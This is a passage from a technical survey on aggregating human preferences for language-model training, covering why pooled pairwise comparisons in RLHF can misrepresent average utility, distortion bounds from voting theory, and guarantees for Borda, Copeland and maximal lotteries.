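Suppose β = 4. A minority values response y at 1 and y′ at 0, and the majority values y at 0 and y′ at 0.1. A minority member picks y 98.2% of the time, and a majority member picks y′ 59.9% of the time. The minority's utility gap is ten times the majority's, but relative to an even split, a minority member adds 48.2 percentage points to y's win rate and a majority member subtracts 9.9, a ratio of less than five to one.

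This happens because the logistic curve is steep near zero and flattens as the utility gap grows. Once someone picks her favourite 98% of the time, a stronger preference can raise that rate by at most two percentage points. When her preference is mild, even a small increase in the gap noticeably changes how often she picks it.

| Minority share | Win rate of y | Average utility of y | Average utility of y′ |
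|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 50.0% | 0.170 | 0.083 |
| 15% | 48.8% | 0.150 | 0.085 |

With a 17% minority, the two responses tie in the pooled data, although y delivers twice as much average utility. With a 15% minority, y loses the pooled comparison. But y has the higher average utility whenever the minority exceeds 9.1%, so between 9.1% and 17%, the response with the higher win rate has the lower average utility.

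A population in which everybody is indifferent between y and y′ also produces a 50% win rate, and there it doesn't matter which response the model gives. Swapping y and y′ in the first population gives a third, which also produces 50% but in which y′ is twice as good. A developer who sees only the win rate can't tell these populations apart, so any policy she chooses will do badly in at least one of them. Gölz and colleagues extend this pattern to many responses that all tie to bound the worst-case loss.

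One might hope that more reliable annotators would help. For pooled data they make this problem worse. The table below gives the size of minority at which y wins half of the comparisons, with the same utilities as before:

| β | Minority share needed for a tie |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% |
| 4 | 17.0% |
| 10 | 31.6% |
| 20 | 43.2% |

When β is 1, the logistic curve is nearly straight over the range of utilities, and the tie falls close to 9.1%, where the average utilities are equal. As β grows, even the majority's mild preference becomes a near-certain choice, and an option's win rate approaches the share of people who prefer it. Noisy choices require more comparisons to estimate the win rate accurately, but they retain more information about how much people care.

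If utilities are unbounded, the error can be arbitrarily large. In an example from Aouad and colleagues, 70% of people gain 1 from a response and the other 30% lose a larger amount M. With β = 1, the 70% pick the response 73% of the time, so their choices alone give it a 51% majority of all comparisons, however large M is.

### The condition for identification

Halpern and colleagues state the general condition: average utility is not identifiable from win rates unless the link between utility differences and choice probabilities is linear. Let F(t) be the probability that someone picks y when she values it more than y′ by t. If F(t) = ½ + kt for some positive number k, averaging over people gives

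win rate of y = ½ + k · (average utility of y − average utility of y′)

and the developer can read the average difference directly from the data, even though she never learns anyone's own utilities. Gölz and colleagues mention a voting model by Caragiannis and Procaccia with this property. Each person's utilities add up to 1, and she votes for each option with probability equal to her utility for it. An option's expected number of votes then equals its total utility.

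When F isn't linear, a counterexample always exists. Write G(t) = F(t) − ½ for the amount by which a gap of t shifts a person's choice probability away from even. Nonlinearity means that there are two gap sizes, s and t, for which G(s)/s and G(t)/t differ. Now let some people prefer y by s and the rest prefer y′ by t, in the proportion G(t) to G(s). The shifts cancel, so the win rate is 50%. The average utility gap is proportional to

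s · G(t) − t · G(s)

which is not zero. The example with the 17% minority uses s = 1 and t = 0.1.

Choice without mistakes is an extreme case of a nonlinear link, since it shows which response a person prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this case to prove their impossibility theorem. Half of one population might gain 3 from a response while the other half loses 1, and in a second population half might gain 1 while the other half loses 3. Both populations split evenly over the response, though the average is +1 in the first and −1 in the second.

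### Disagreement and the variance term

Shirali and colleagues calculate how far pooling departs from averaging individuals' rewards. Their own argument for targeting the average starts from the fact that Bradley–Terry choices determine each person's reward only up to a constant. A sensible rule therefore shouldn't change its ranking when we add a constant to someone's rewards. They show that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums meet this requirement, and they see no good general reason for unequal weights.

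Let Δ be a person's utility gap between two responses, multiplied by β, and let Δ̄ be its average over people. Fitting each person separately and then averaging would recover Δ̄. The pooled win rate is the average of σ(Δ), whereas RLHF and DPO interpret it as σ of a single gap. The two would agree if σ were a straight line. For a curve, a Taylor expansion around Δ̄ gives

win rate ≈ σ(Δ̄) + ½ · σ″(Δ̄) · Var(Δ)

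where σ″ measures the curvature and Var(Δ) is the variance of the gap across people. The curvature is negative when Δ̄ is positive and positive when Δ̄ is negative, so disagreement pulls the win rate towards 50%.

In the example with the 15% minority, the average gap Δ̄ is 0.26. If everyone shared that gap, y would win 56.5% of comparisons. Correcting for the variance of 2.47 lowers the prediction to 52.5%. The actual win rate is 48.8%, so the variance term accounts for about half of the drop from 56.5%. The rest comes from the lopsided distribution of preferences, in which a few people strongly prefer one response and many weakly prefer the other.

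Aouad and colleagues prove that if individual utility gaps between two responses are spread symmetrically around their average, the response with the higher average utility always wins the majority. When the average gap is zero, the upward and downward deviations cancel and the win rate is exactly 50%. The win rate then rises with the average gap. The response with the lower average utility can therefore win a single pair only if the gaps are spread asymmetrically.

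Symmetry doesn't guarantee that the Borda ranking matches average utility, though. Suppose β = 1 and half the population values response x at 6 and the other half at −4, while everyone values y at 0.9 and z at 0. Response x has the highest average, at 1, and narrowly beats both y and z in pairwise comparisons. But it beats z only 50.8% of the time, compared with the 73% we would expect if everyone valued x at 1. Response y beats z 71% of the time. If the developer samples the responses equally often, y has a Borda score of 0.57 and x has 0.50, so pooled training favours y. Many people would be happy with that outcome, given how much half the population dislikes x. It still departs from average utility, and it does so because of the curvature of σ, not because anyone decided to penalise controversial responses.

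Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda ranking matches average utility when individual deviations from the average are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for every response, provided that distribution is not too unusual. Response x violates this condition because opinions about it vary far more than opinions about y or z. Independent lapses of attention might satisfy it, but differences in values probably won't, because some responses are more divisive than others.

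Adding the variance term to the training formula would reduce the error, but the developer would have to know the variance. Shirali and colleagues prove that no M-estimator can estimate it consistently from anonymous comparisons. M-estimators include most practical methods that learn by minimising an average loss. Data that linked two comparisons by the same person would be enough to estimate the variance.

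## Distortion in voting theory

Pooled comparisons don't reveal average utility, so a developer needs to know how much average utility a method can lose. Computer scientists had already studied this question for elections. In 2006, Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein considered software agents that compute an exact utility for every option but vote by ranking the options. A ranking omits how strongly an agent prefers one option to another, so the winner may have less total utility than some other option. Procaccia and Rosenschein called the worst-case loss *distortion*.

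Caragiannis and Procaccia (2010), in *Voting Almost Maximizes Social Welfare Despite Limited Communication*, describe a case where some loss might be worth accepting. Several Mars rovers must choose among a million joint plans. A rover must send about 20 million bits to rate every plan from one to a million, but only 20 bits to identify its highest-rated plan. For human voters, the obstacle is mental effort. Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, in *Optimal Social Choice Functions*, argue that people find it much easier to rank options than to put numbers on them.

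### The definition

Take m alternatives and any number of voters, each with a non-negative utility for every alternative. A voting rule turns the voters' rankings into a lottery over alternatives. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2022), in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, define distortion in three steps:

1. If we know everyone's utilities, the distortion of a lottery is the highest average utility of any alternative, divided by the average utility of the lottery.
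2. If we know only the rankings, it is the largest such ratio over all the utilities that fit those rankings. The analyst has to say which utilities are admissible, for example those that sum to 1 for each voter.
3. The distortion of a voting rule is the largest value from step 2 over all possible sets of rankings of m alternatives, with any number of voters.

In one line, writing f(R) for the lottery that rule f selects given rankings R:

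dist(f) = max over R, and over utilities that fit R, of (highest average utility) / AvgUtil(f(R))

Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, since a rule may approach the worst ratio without reaching it. A voter who values two alternatives equally may rank either one above the other.

Suppose there are two alternatives and each voter's utilities sum to 1:

| Voters | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 1 | 0 |
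| Half | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Average | 0.745 | 0.255 |

The vote is tied. If the rule breaks the tie in favour of y, the ratio is 0.745/0.255, or 2.9, and it approaches 3 as the second half of the voters approach indifference. Majority rule can't do worse than 3 here, because at least half the voters value the winner at 0.5 or more, so its average is at least 0.25 and the loser's is at most 0.75. On a tie, a rule that tosses a coin gets an average of 0.5 whatever the utilities are, so it loses at most a factor of 1.5.

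An alternative that most voters rank first can have less total utility than another. In an example from Ebadian and colleagues, three voters rank three alternatives a, b, c; b, a, c; and a, c, b. Two of the three put a first. If the first voter values a and b at ½ each, the second values only b, and the third values all three equally, then b has a total utility of 11/6, against 5/6 for a. The safest lottery for these rankings picks a 59% of the time and b otherwise. The best alternative's total utility is then less than 1.55 times the lottery's expected total utility, for any utilities that fit the rankings and sum to 1 for each voter. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026) calls a rule *instance-optimal* if it finds the safest lottery for every set of rankings.

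### What a rule can guarantee from rankings

With no restriction on utilities, rankings are almost useless for this purpose. Suppose each of the m alternatives is some voter's favourite. Any lottery gives some alternative a probability of at most 1/m, and the voter who ranks it first might value it a million times more than anyone values anything else. The ratio is then close to m. A rule that ignores the votes and picks an alternative at random guarantees a ratio of at most m, because it picks the best one with probability 1/m. Rules that always pick a single winner can't guarantee any finite ratio.

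Researchers therefore usually assume *unit-sum* utilities, as in the examples above. The plurality rule, which elects the alternative that the most voters rank first, then has a distortion of at most m². At least 1/m of the voters rank the winner first, and each of them gets a utility of at least 1/m from it. The winner's average utility is therefore at least 1/m², while no alternative can average more than 1.

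Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, give a construction that shows no deterministic rule can improve on the order of m². With 12 alternatives, ten are each the favourite of a tenth of the voters, and the other two, y and z, are each the second choice of half the voters. If the rule elects y or z, the winner could be worth nothing to anyone, because every voter might care only about her favourite. So the rule has to elect one of the ten favourites. Suppose the winner's supporters rank y second and are indifferent among all 12 alternatives, so that each is worth 1/12 to them. If everyone else gives the winner no value, its average value is 1/120. The voters who rank z second might value z at ½, and z's average value would then be about 0.26, which is 31 times the winner's.

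Procaccia and Rosenschein showed that Borda has unbounded distortion even with unit-sum utilities. Suppose three voters rank four alternatives in the orders abcd, cbda and dbac. Alternative b beats each of the others on two of the three ballots and has the highest Borda score. But no voter ranks it first, so if each voter gets utility only from her favourite, Borda selects an alternative with zero utility. Pooled reward learning in RLHF also ranks responses by Borda score, but Gölz and colleagues show that the loss is bounded when people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model.

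Randomisation reduces the worst-case loss considerably, but Boutilier and colleagues prove that every randomised rule still has distortion of at least order √m. With 100 alternatives and ten equal groups of voters, each with a different favourite, any lottery gives at least one favourite a probability of 10% or less. If the group that ranks this alternative first values only that alternative, and everyone else is indifferent among all 100, the alternative's average utility is 0.109. The lottery's average utility is at most 0.019, so the ratio is at least 5.7.

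They also found a simple rule that comes close to this limit. A voter's third choice is worth at most ⅓ to her, because her first two choices are worth at least as much and the total is 1. More generally, her k-th choice is worth at most 1/k. The *harmonic rule* gives an alternative 1/k points for each voter who ranks it k-th. Half the time it picks an alternative with probability proportional to its points, which favours those that could have high utility. The rest of the time it picks uniformly at random, which guarantees voters an average utility of at least 1/(2m) in expectation. The rule's distortion is at most 2√(m(ln m + 1)).

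Ebadian and colleagues later removed the logarithmic factor, achieving distortion of order √m. Their rule uses a small committee of alternatives, chosen so that as many voters as possible rank some member highly. This helps because the voters in a large group may be the only ones who care, so a rule that gives little weight to their favourites risks a large loss.

A language model's policy is a lottery over responses, so the bounds for randomised voting rules are the natural ones to apply. But training that strongly maximises reward makes the policy nearly deterministic, which removes most of the benefit of randomising.

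All of these are worst-case results. *Beyond the worst case* (2023) observes that distortion evaluates a rule on its worst set of votes, however rarely such votes occur. Borda's distortion can be unbounded, but Boutilier and colleagues prove that it has the highest expected welfare of any rule that uses only rankings if each voter's utility for each alternative is an independent, uniform draw between 0 and 1. Which result matters more depends on whether real utilities resemble independent draws, which is unlikely because groups of voters share interests.

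Distortion also depends on how voters turn their utilities into votes. In Caragiannis and Procaccia's model of random voting, where the chance of a vote equals the voter's utility, plurality's distortion approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. With 100 alternatives and a million voters, their bound is about 1.17. But if voters convert utilities into votes deterministically, plurality has a distortion of order m² for m alternatives, whichever conversion they use.

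### Distances instead of utilities

A second branch of the literature uses costs instead of utilities. Voters and candidates are points in a space, as in a map of political opinion, and a voter's cost for a candidate is the distance between them. The voting rule receives only the rankings as input. *Metric distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the chosen candidate's average cost to the lowest average cost of any candidate.

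Suppose half the voters stand where candidate b does and the other half stand midway between a and b. If a and b are one unit apart, the voters' average distance is 0.75 from a and 0.25 from b. The voters in the middle could all rank a first, which would tie the vote, and a deterministic rule that breaks the tie in favour of a has a ratio of 3. In this setting, 3 is also the best guarantee a deterministic rule can give, for any number of candidates. Anshelevich and colleagues recount that proving this took several papers, ending with one by Gkatzelis and colleagues in 2020.

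Randomised rules can do better. *Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion* (Ye, 2026) lowered the best known guarantee from 2.753 to 2.5, and no rule can get below about 2.11. Ye's rule runs one of two lotteries, each with probability one half. The first is a maximal lottery, which no other lottery beats in expected pairwise comparison. The second, the *veto lottery*, starts by giving each candidate a score equal to their share of first places. Every voter then steadily lowers the score of their least favourite candidate among those whose score is still above zero. The lottery picks candidates with probability proportional to their average score over the whole process.

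The mixture helps because the veto lottery does well when most voters agree on which candidates are poor, and the maximal lottery does better when they don't. Let r be the share of voters who rank some candidate above another who is better by more than a given distance. At each such distance, Ye bounds the loss from the maximal lottery by the smaller of r and ½, and the loss from the veto lottery by r². If the loss is at most γr at every distance, the distortion is at most 1 + 2γ. For either lottery alone, γ is 1 and the guarantee is 3. For the equal mixture, the average of the two bounds never exceeds ¾r, so the guarantee is 2.5.

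A developer could not use the veto lottery with pooled comparisons, because it requires each voter's ranking and pooled comparisons give only the share who prefer one response to another. Ye notes that no rule restricted to those shares can have a distortion below 3.

These guarantees are so much better than √m because the triangle inequality excludes many patterns of preference. For any two voters i and j and any two candidates x and y,

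|d(j, x) − d(j, y)| ≤ d(x, y) ≤ d(i, x) + d(i, y)

So if one voter cares a great deal about the choice between x and y, no other voter can be close to both. In the college-application example, a low-income student's distances to the two responses differ by 1, so each high-income student's two distances must add up to at least 1. Those two distances differ by 0.2, so they are at least 0.6 for the grant response and 0.4 for the other. If high-income students are at those minimum distances and low-income students are at distance 0 from the grant response, the average distances are 0.48 for the grant response and 0.52 for the other, a ratio of only 1.08.

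That may suit politics, where someone midway between two distant parties probably dislikes both, but it suits this prompt less well. A high-income student who doesn't need the grant might be happy with either response. The metric assumption rules out cases where most people are well served by either response but a minority has a great deal at stake.

Goyal and Sarmasarkar (2024), in *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, add noise to the votes. In their main example, a voter ranks x above y with probability

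1 / (1 + (d(x)/d(y))^θ)

where d is her distance from each candidate and a higher θ means more reliable votes. With θ = 2, a voter who is twice as far from y as from x ranks x higher 80% of the time. The noise changes which rules look good, as their results for large elections show:

| Rule | Distortion without noise | Distortion with θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 3 | At least of order √m |
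| Copeland | 5 | At most 2 |
| Borda | 2m − 1 | Bounded for any m |
| Plurality | 2m − 1 | Of order m |
| Plurality veto | 3 | At least of order m^(1/3) |

Plurality veto is a deterministic rule in which voters take turns vetoing candidates. Random dictatorship elects a random voter's first choice. Both rules do well without noise, but when there are many candidates, noise has a good chance of putting a distant one first on a ballot. Copeland and Borda use every pairwise comparison, which averages out more of the noise.

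Although this resembles the Bradley–Terry model, choices depend on the *ratio* of distances, not on a difference in utilities. Doubling all of a voter's distances leaves her choice probabilities unchanged, whereas doubling her utilities under the Bradley–Terry model with a fixed β makes her choices more reliable. A bound for one kind of noise therefore doesn't carry over to the other.

### Scales set by assumption

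Boutilier and colleagues defend unit-sum utilities as a way to give voters equal "weights", since each has the same number of utility points to distribute. They acknowledge that their approach assumes we can compare utilities between people and that von Neumann–Morgenstern theory provides little basis for this, a point Harsanyi's critics also pressed.

Other conventions make different comparisons. *Unit-range* utilities, as Ebadian and colleagues define them, have a maximum of 1 for each voter, though the minimum needn't be 0. Gölz and colleagues require only that utilities lie between 0 and 1, which is weaker than either convention. The choice can determine which alternative is best. Suppose 40% of voters want only a, while 60% like b, c and d equally and have no use for a:

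| Convention | Average utility of a | Average utility of b, c or d |
|---|---|---|
| Unit-sum | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Unit-range | 0.4 | 0.6 |

A rule that elects a makes the best choice under unit-sum utilities but loses a third of the achievable average under unit-range utilities. The voters are the same in both rows, but unit-sum gives a voter less influence over each option the more options she likes. If we add a paraphrase of b that the 60% like just as much, b's unit-sum average falls to 0.15. Language models produce paraphrases easily, so unit-sum seems a particularly poor fit for them.

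The worst-to-best scaling that Karni and Weymark use has a more principled defence. Economists call the resulting sum *relative utilitarianism*, and *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) lists three papers that derive it from axioms. In one of them, Dhillon and Mertens assume that the alternatives include each person's best and worst options from a "universal" set. A handful of sampled responses to one prompt probably doesn't meet that condition. If the responses are nearly equivalent for one user but one of them could harm another user, scaling both users' utilities to the same range treats their stakes as equal.

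*Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz, 2019) collects the usual defences of a common scale. A common scale gives everyone an equal say and prevents people from gaining influence by inflating their numbers. Aziz also admits to a "somewhat 'self-serving'" reason, which is that there is little hope of a reasonable bound when utilities are unbounded. This is a fair defence of normalisation as a tool for comparing voting rules, because without it no randomised rule can improve on the guarantee of picking at random. But it does not show that people's utilities actually share a common scale.

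Aziz proposes a weaker conclusion that doesn't depend on how each person's utilities are scaled. Suppose a policy achieves at least a third of the best possible average on normalised utilities. Then no other policy can give everyone at least three times her current utility and someone more than that. If we multiply one person's utilities by 10, her utility under every policy grows by the same factor, so the conclusion still holds. It doesn't require comparing one person's gains with another's, but we learn much less from it about average welfare.

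### The choice of zero

Even Aziz's version depends on where zero is. If we add 1 to every utility in the two-alternative example, the averages become 1.745 and 1.255, and the ratio falls from 2.9 to 1.4. Adding 9 instead lowers it to 1.05, and subtracting 0.25 raises it to 99, although subtracting makes some utilities negative, which the definition doesn't allow. Adding a constant to every utility doesn't change anyone's choices among lotteries, so a ratio of two von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities is as meaningless as the claim that 20°C is twice as warm as 10°C.

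The same issue complicates comparisons between the metric bounds and the others. If we subtract any set of utilities between 0 and 1 from 1.5, the results satisfy the triangle inequality and can serve as distances. In the election with 12 alternatives, the winner's average utility of 0.008 becomes an average cost of 1.49, and z's average of 0.26 becomes a cost of 1.24. A ratio of 31 in utilities becomes a ratio of 1.2 in costs, so a metric distortion of 3 doesn't imply that voters get a third of the utility they could have had.

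A distortion of 3 means that "people get a third of the welfare they could have had" only if zero utility has some meaning, such as the value of receiving no response. Voting papers generally set the zero by convention. Changing the zero may change which population is the worst case, so in principle it could even change which of two methods has the lower distortion. It would not change which method gives the higher average utility in any one population.

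The difference between the best average utility and the achieved one, often called *regret*, doesn't depend on where we put the zero. In the two-alternative example it is always 0.49. Regret still requires people's utilities to be measured in a common unit. Another option is to replace the average with the product of people's utilities, known as Nash welfare. Ebadian and colleagues show that distortion measured this way is the same for unit-sum, unit-range and unrestricted non-negative utilities, and that the best rule achieves distortion of order log m. This measure doesn't depend on anyone's unit, but it still depends on the zero.

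Gölz and colleagues assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, but this alone would not bound the distortion if people always chose what they valued most. Suppose 51% of users value y at 0.001 and x at 0, and the other 49% value x at 1 and y at 0. Majority rule elects y, but x has 961 times the average utility. We can make the ratio as large as we like by shrinking the 0.001. The bound becomes finite only when choices are noisy and everyone has the same β, because a user who values the two options almost equally then chooses almost at random.

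## Bounds when the policy is free to move

The amount of average utility that pooling can lose depends on how the developer turns comparisons into a policy. Gölz and colleagues first work out this loss with no limit on how far the policy may move from the reference model. They describe this case as a test of whether training pushes the model towards higher average utility at all.

The model covers one prompt with a finite set of responses. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, everyone has the same β, and annotators are drawn at random from the users. The developer has unlimited comparisons of responses drawn independently from a distribution μ. With no limit on how far the policy can move, RLHF puts all its probability on the response with the highest Borda score.

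### A tangent and a chord

Win rates don't determine average utilities, but they do constrain them. Write G(t) = σ(βt) − ½ for the amount by which a utility gap of t moves a user's choice probability away from even. For positive gaps the logistic curve bends downwards. It therefore lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope β/4, and above the chord from t = 0 to t = 1, which has slope G(1):

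G(1) · t ≤ G(t) ≤ (β/4) · t for t between 0 and 1

For negative gaps the inequalities reverse, because G(−t) = −G(t). Gölz and colleagues use these two lines to prove a *linearisation lemma*. For any responses x and y,

p(x over y) − ½ ≤ (β/4) · AvgUtil(x) − G(1) · AvgUtil(y)

To prove it, take one user. If she values x at least as much as y, the tangent gives G(u(x) − u(y)) ≤ (β/4) · (u(x) − u(y)). Replacing β/4 with the smaller number G(1) in front of u(y) can only raise the right side, since u(y) isn't negative. If she values y more, the chord gives G(u(x) − u(y)) ≤ G(1) · (u(x) − u(y)), and replacing G(1) with β/4 in front of u(x) can only raise the right side again. Either way her choice probability satisfies the inequality, and averaging over users gives the lemma. Swapping x and y gives a matching lower bound:

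p(x over y) − ½ ≥ G(1) · AvgUtil(x) − (β/4) · AvgUtil(y)

If x wins at least half of its comparisons with y, the left side of the first inequality is at least zero. So AvgUtil(y) is at most D times AvgUtil(x), where D is the ratio of the two slopes:

D(β) = (β/4) / G(1) = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

D is 1 for a straight line and grows as the curve flattens at the ends. For large β it is close to β/2.

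| β | Chance of picking a response worth 0 over one worth 1 | D(β) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 2.07 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 |

To judge which row is realistic, Gölz and colleagues suppose that a user picks the worst possible response over the best possible one 1% of the time, which makes β the natural logarithm of 99, or about 4.6. The resulting factor of 2.34, which they call "quite reasonable" for a worst case, guarantees at least 43% of the best achievable average.

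The 1% figure is illustrative, not measured, and it applies to a pair of responses at opposite ends of the utility scale. Many prompts never produce such a pair. If a prompt's utilities only run from 0 to 0.5, the relevant factor is D(2.3), or 1.41.

The assumption that all users share the same β matters more. If β varies between 1 and 5 across users, the lemma still holds with the tangent taken from the most reliable users and the chord from the least reliable, but the ratio of slopes is 5.4, compared with 2.5 if everyone had a β of 5. The worst case is a careless minority with a great deal at stake and a careful majority with mild preferences.

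### Borda and unconstrained RLHF

Let w be the response with the highest Borda score and x the one with the highest average utility. The two may never meet directly in a way that favours w, so the lemma can't compare them in one step. Gölz and colleagues compare both with a random opponent drawn from μ. Averaging the lemma's upper bound over opponents of w, and its lower bound over opponents of x, gives

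Borda(w) − ½ ≤ (β/4) · AvgUtil(w) − G(1) · AvgUtil(μ)

Borda(x) − ½ ≥ G(1) · AvgUtil(x) − (β/4) · AvgUtil(μ)

Here AvgUtil(μ) is the average utility of a response drawn from μ. Borda scores average ½ under μ, because whenever one response wins a comparison, another loses it, so the winner's score is at least ½. The first line then implies AvgUtil(μ) ≤ D · AvgUtil(w).

Since Borda(w) is also at least Borda(x), we can combine the two lines:

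G(1) · AvgUtil(x) ≤ (β/4) · AvgUtil(w) + (β/4 − G(1)) · AvgUtil(μ)

Substituting the bound on AvgUtil(μ) turns the right side into (β/4) · D · AvgUtil(w), and dividing by G(1) gives AvgUtil(x) ≤ D² · AvgUtil(w). Borda, and hence RLHF with no limit on how far the policy moves, therefore loses at most a factor of D² in average utility. The factor is squared because the proof uses the lemma twice, first to compare the winner with a typical opponent and then to compare that opponent with the best response.

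For reliable annotators this was too pessimistic. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, lowered the bound to 2D, which grows in proportion to β instead of β². There is a short way to see why it holds. For any opponent z, every user satisfies

2G(u(w) − u(z)) − G(u(x) − u(z)) ≤ (β/2) · u(w) − G(1) · u(x)

Suppose first that u(w) = 0. We then need 2G(u(z)) + G(u(x) − u(z)) to be at least G(1) · u(x). If x is worth more to her than z, the chord bounds both terms from below, and their sum is at least G(1) · (u(x) + u(z)). If x is worth less than z, the second term is negative, but it cancels at most one of the two copies of G(u(z)). The other copy is at least G(1) · u(z), which exceeds G(1) · u(x). Raising u(w) from zero adds at most (β/2) · u(w) to the left side, because the slope of G is never more than β/4.

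Averaging the left side over users and opponents gives 2(Borda(w) − ½) − (Borda(x) − ½). This can't be negative, because Borda(w) is at least ½ and at least Borda(x). So G(1) · AvgUtil(x) ≤ (β/2) · AvgUtil(w), and the ratio is at most 2D.

The same inequality applies to the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. A Copeland winner either beats x directly or beats some z that beats x, since otherwise x would have won more contests. In the second case, we apply the inequality to that z alone. Alipour and Goyal prove the 2D bound for both Borda and Copeland. They find the match surprising because Copeland does much better than Borda when the measure is distance.

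The older bound, D², is still the smaller of the two when D is below 2, which happens when β is below about 3.8. It is therefore the better one for a developer with noisy annotators to use.

How bad can Borda actually be? Gölz and colleagues construct a population with three types of user. Here is a version with β = 10:

| Share of users | Response a | Response b | Response c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
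| 4% | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 91.5% | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Average utility | 0.0715 | 0.045 | 0.0095 |

Response c wins 50.1% of its comparisons with b, because 95.5% of users prefer c very slightly. Response a has over seven times the average utility of c but wins only 49.96% of its comparisons with b. The first group prefers b to a by only 0.3 in utility but picks b 95% of the time, which cancels the second group's much stronger preference for a.

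If b makes up 95% of the sample and the other two share the rest, a response's Borda score is mostly its win rate against b. Response c has the highest score by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so RLHF always returns it. Users get an average utility of 0.0095 when they could have had 0.0715, a ratio of 7.5.

A developer who samples 40 responses equally often creates the same situation if 38 of them are paraphrases of b, so sampling one response that often is less contrived than it may seem.

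Making the mild preferences smaller and tuning the other numbers pushes the ratio somewhat higher. The table compares the loss this construction reaches with the proven upper limit, taking whichever of D² and 2D is smaller:

| β | Borda's worst case is at least | Borda's worst case is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 4 | 2.68 | 4.15 |
| 4.6 | 3.15 | 4.69 |
| 10 | 8.03 | 10.00 |

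The lower bound and the upper bound, 2D, both approach β as β grows, so the worst case is known to leading order for very reliable annotators. At the illustrative value of β = 4.6, the bounds still differ. In the worst population, standard RLHF could leave users with anywhere from a fifth to a third of the achievable average, and nobody has shown the exact fraction.

### Maximal lotteries

A direct comparison with the best response would need the lemma only once. The developer doesn't know which response is best, but she can choose a lottery that is expected to win at least half of its comparisons against any response.

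Suppose two players each choose a lottery over responses, and one response is drawn from each lottery. The first player's payoff is the win rate of her response against the other's, minus ½, and the second player's payoff is the negative of that. The rules treat both players alike, so neither has an advantage under best play. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, some lottery π therefore guarantees an expected payoff of at least zero against every opposing lottery. Such a π is called a maximal lottery, and a developer can compute one from the win rates by linear programming.

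In particular, π wins at least half of its comparisons against a policy that always returns x, the best response. The lemma is linear in average utility, so it applies to lotteries too:

0 ≤ p(π over x) − ½ ≤ (β/4) · AvgUtil(π) − G(1) · AvgUtil(x)

So AvgUtil(x) ≤ D · AvgUtil(π), which means the distortion of maximal lotteries is at most D, about half of Borda's for large β. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) trains a language model toward such a lottery, and it keeps its guarantee when the policy must stay near the reference model.

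When one response beats every other, the maximal lottery always returns it. Randomising matters when no response beats all the others, as in the three-type population, where b narrowly beats a, a wins 52% of its comparisons with c, and c narrowly beats b. Halpern and colleagues note that such majority cycles can arise even when each annotator's preferences are consistent.

In a cycle of three, the maximal lottery gives each response a probability proportional to the winning margin between the other two. Here the probabilities are 92% for b, 6% for a and 2% for c. Average utility is 0.046, so the loss is a factor of 1.55 instead of 7.5.

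The lottery depends only on win rates, so how often the developer samples b doesn't affect it. Exact copies of b would only split its 92% among themselves. But Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies, however close, can change the lottery.

A method with a better worst case can still do worse in a particular population. If the developer samples a, b and c equally often, a has the highest Borda score, and RLHF finds the best response. The maximal lottery still returns b 92% of the time. It protects against an unlucky sampling distribution, but a developer who knows that hers is reasonable may not want to accept a worse result in exchange.

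### What no rule can beat

Gölz and colleagues also show that if each user provides only one comparison, no method can guarantee a factor better than D once there are many responses. Their proof extends the earlier example, with β = 4 and a 17% minority, to many responses. The minority values one special response at 1 and the rest at 0. The majority values the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.1.

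Users are indifferent among the ordinary responses, and the special response ties with each of them, so every win rate is 50%. As before, the special response has an average utility of 0.170, and each ordinary response has 0.083.

With 100 responses there are 100 such populations, which differ only in which response is special. All of them produce the same data, a series of independent fair coin tosses. Whatever the method does with those tosses, it must give some response a probability of at most 1%. In the population where that response is the special one, users get at most 0.01 · 0.170 + 0.99 · 0.083, or 0.084, and the loss is a factor of 2.03.

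The general ratio of the two averages is G(ε)/(ε · G(1)), where ε is the majority's mild preference. As ε shrinks, G(ε)/ε approaches the tangent slope β/4, so the ratio approaches D. With more responses, the chance of picking the special one by luck also approaches zero. For β = 4 the limit is 2.07, so the example was already close to it.

With only two responses luck helps a good deal. A coin toss between them delivers 0.126 on average and loses a factor of 1.34.

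The argument fails if each user makes several comparisons and the developer records which ones came from the same person. Suppose each user compares response a with two others, and her errors are independent. Then 30% of users pick a both times if it is the special response, because the minority nearly always picks it, compared with 25% if another response is special. A method that uses these pairs of answers could find the special response even though the win rates are the same in both cases.

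For that case, Gölz and colleagues prove a result about methods that limit the probability of a *Condorcet loser*, a response that loses to every other response by majority. If the majority values the ordinary responses at slightly more than 0.1, the special response becomes a Condorcet loser but is still about twice as good on average. With m responses, any method that gives a Condorcet loser a probability of at most 1/m then does as badly as before, however many comparisons each user makes. Borda and maximal lotteries both meet this condition.

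Voting theorists usually want a rule to avoid Condorcet losers, and Gölz and colleagues call a rule that could exploit the correlations "arguably unnatural". That judgment seems fair for elections, but a developer who wants high average utility has less reason to accept it, because in these populations she should return the response that loses every majority contest.

The bound of D also requires a method that can randomise. Alipour and Goyal consider rules that choose a single response from pairwise margins rounded to some fixed precision. For large β, the distortion of these rules is at least about 0.625β, compared with 0.5β for maximal lotteries. A strongly optimised model that always gives one answer therefore has a slightly weaker guarantee than randomising would allow.

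### Why the number of responses drops out

None of these bounds depends on m, the number of responses. In classical voting theory, the loss grows at least as fast as √m, even for randomised rules. It seems odd that adding errors to people's choices should improve the guarantee.

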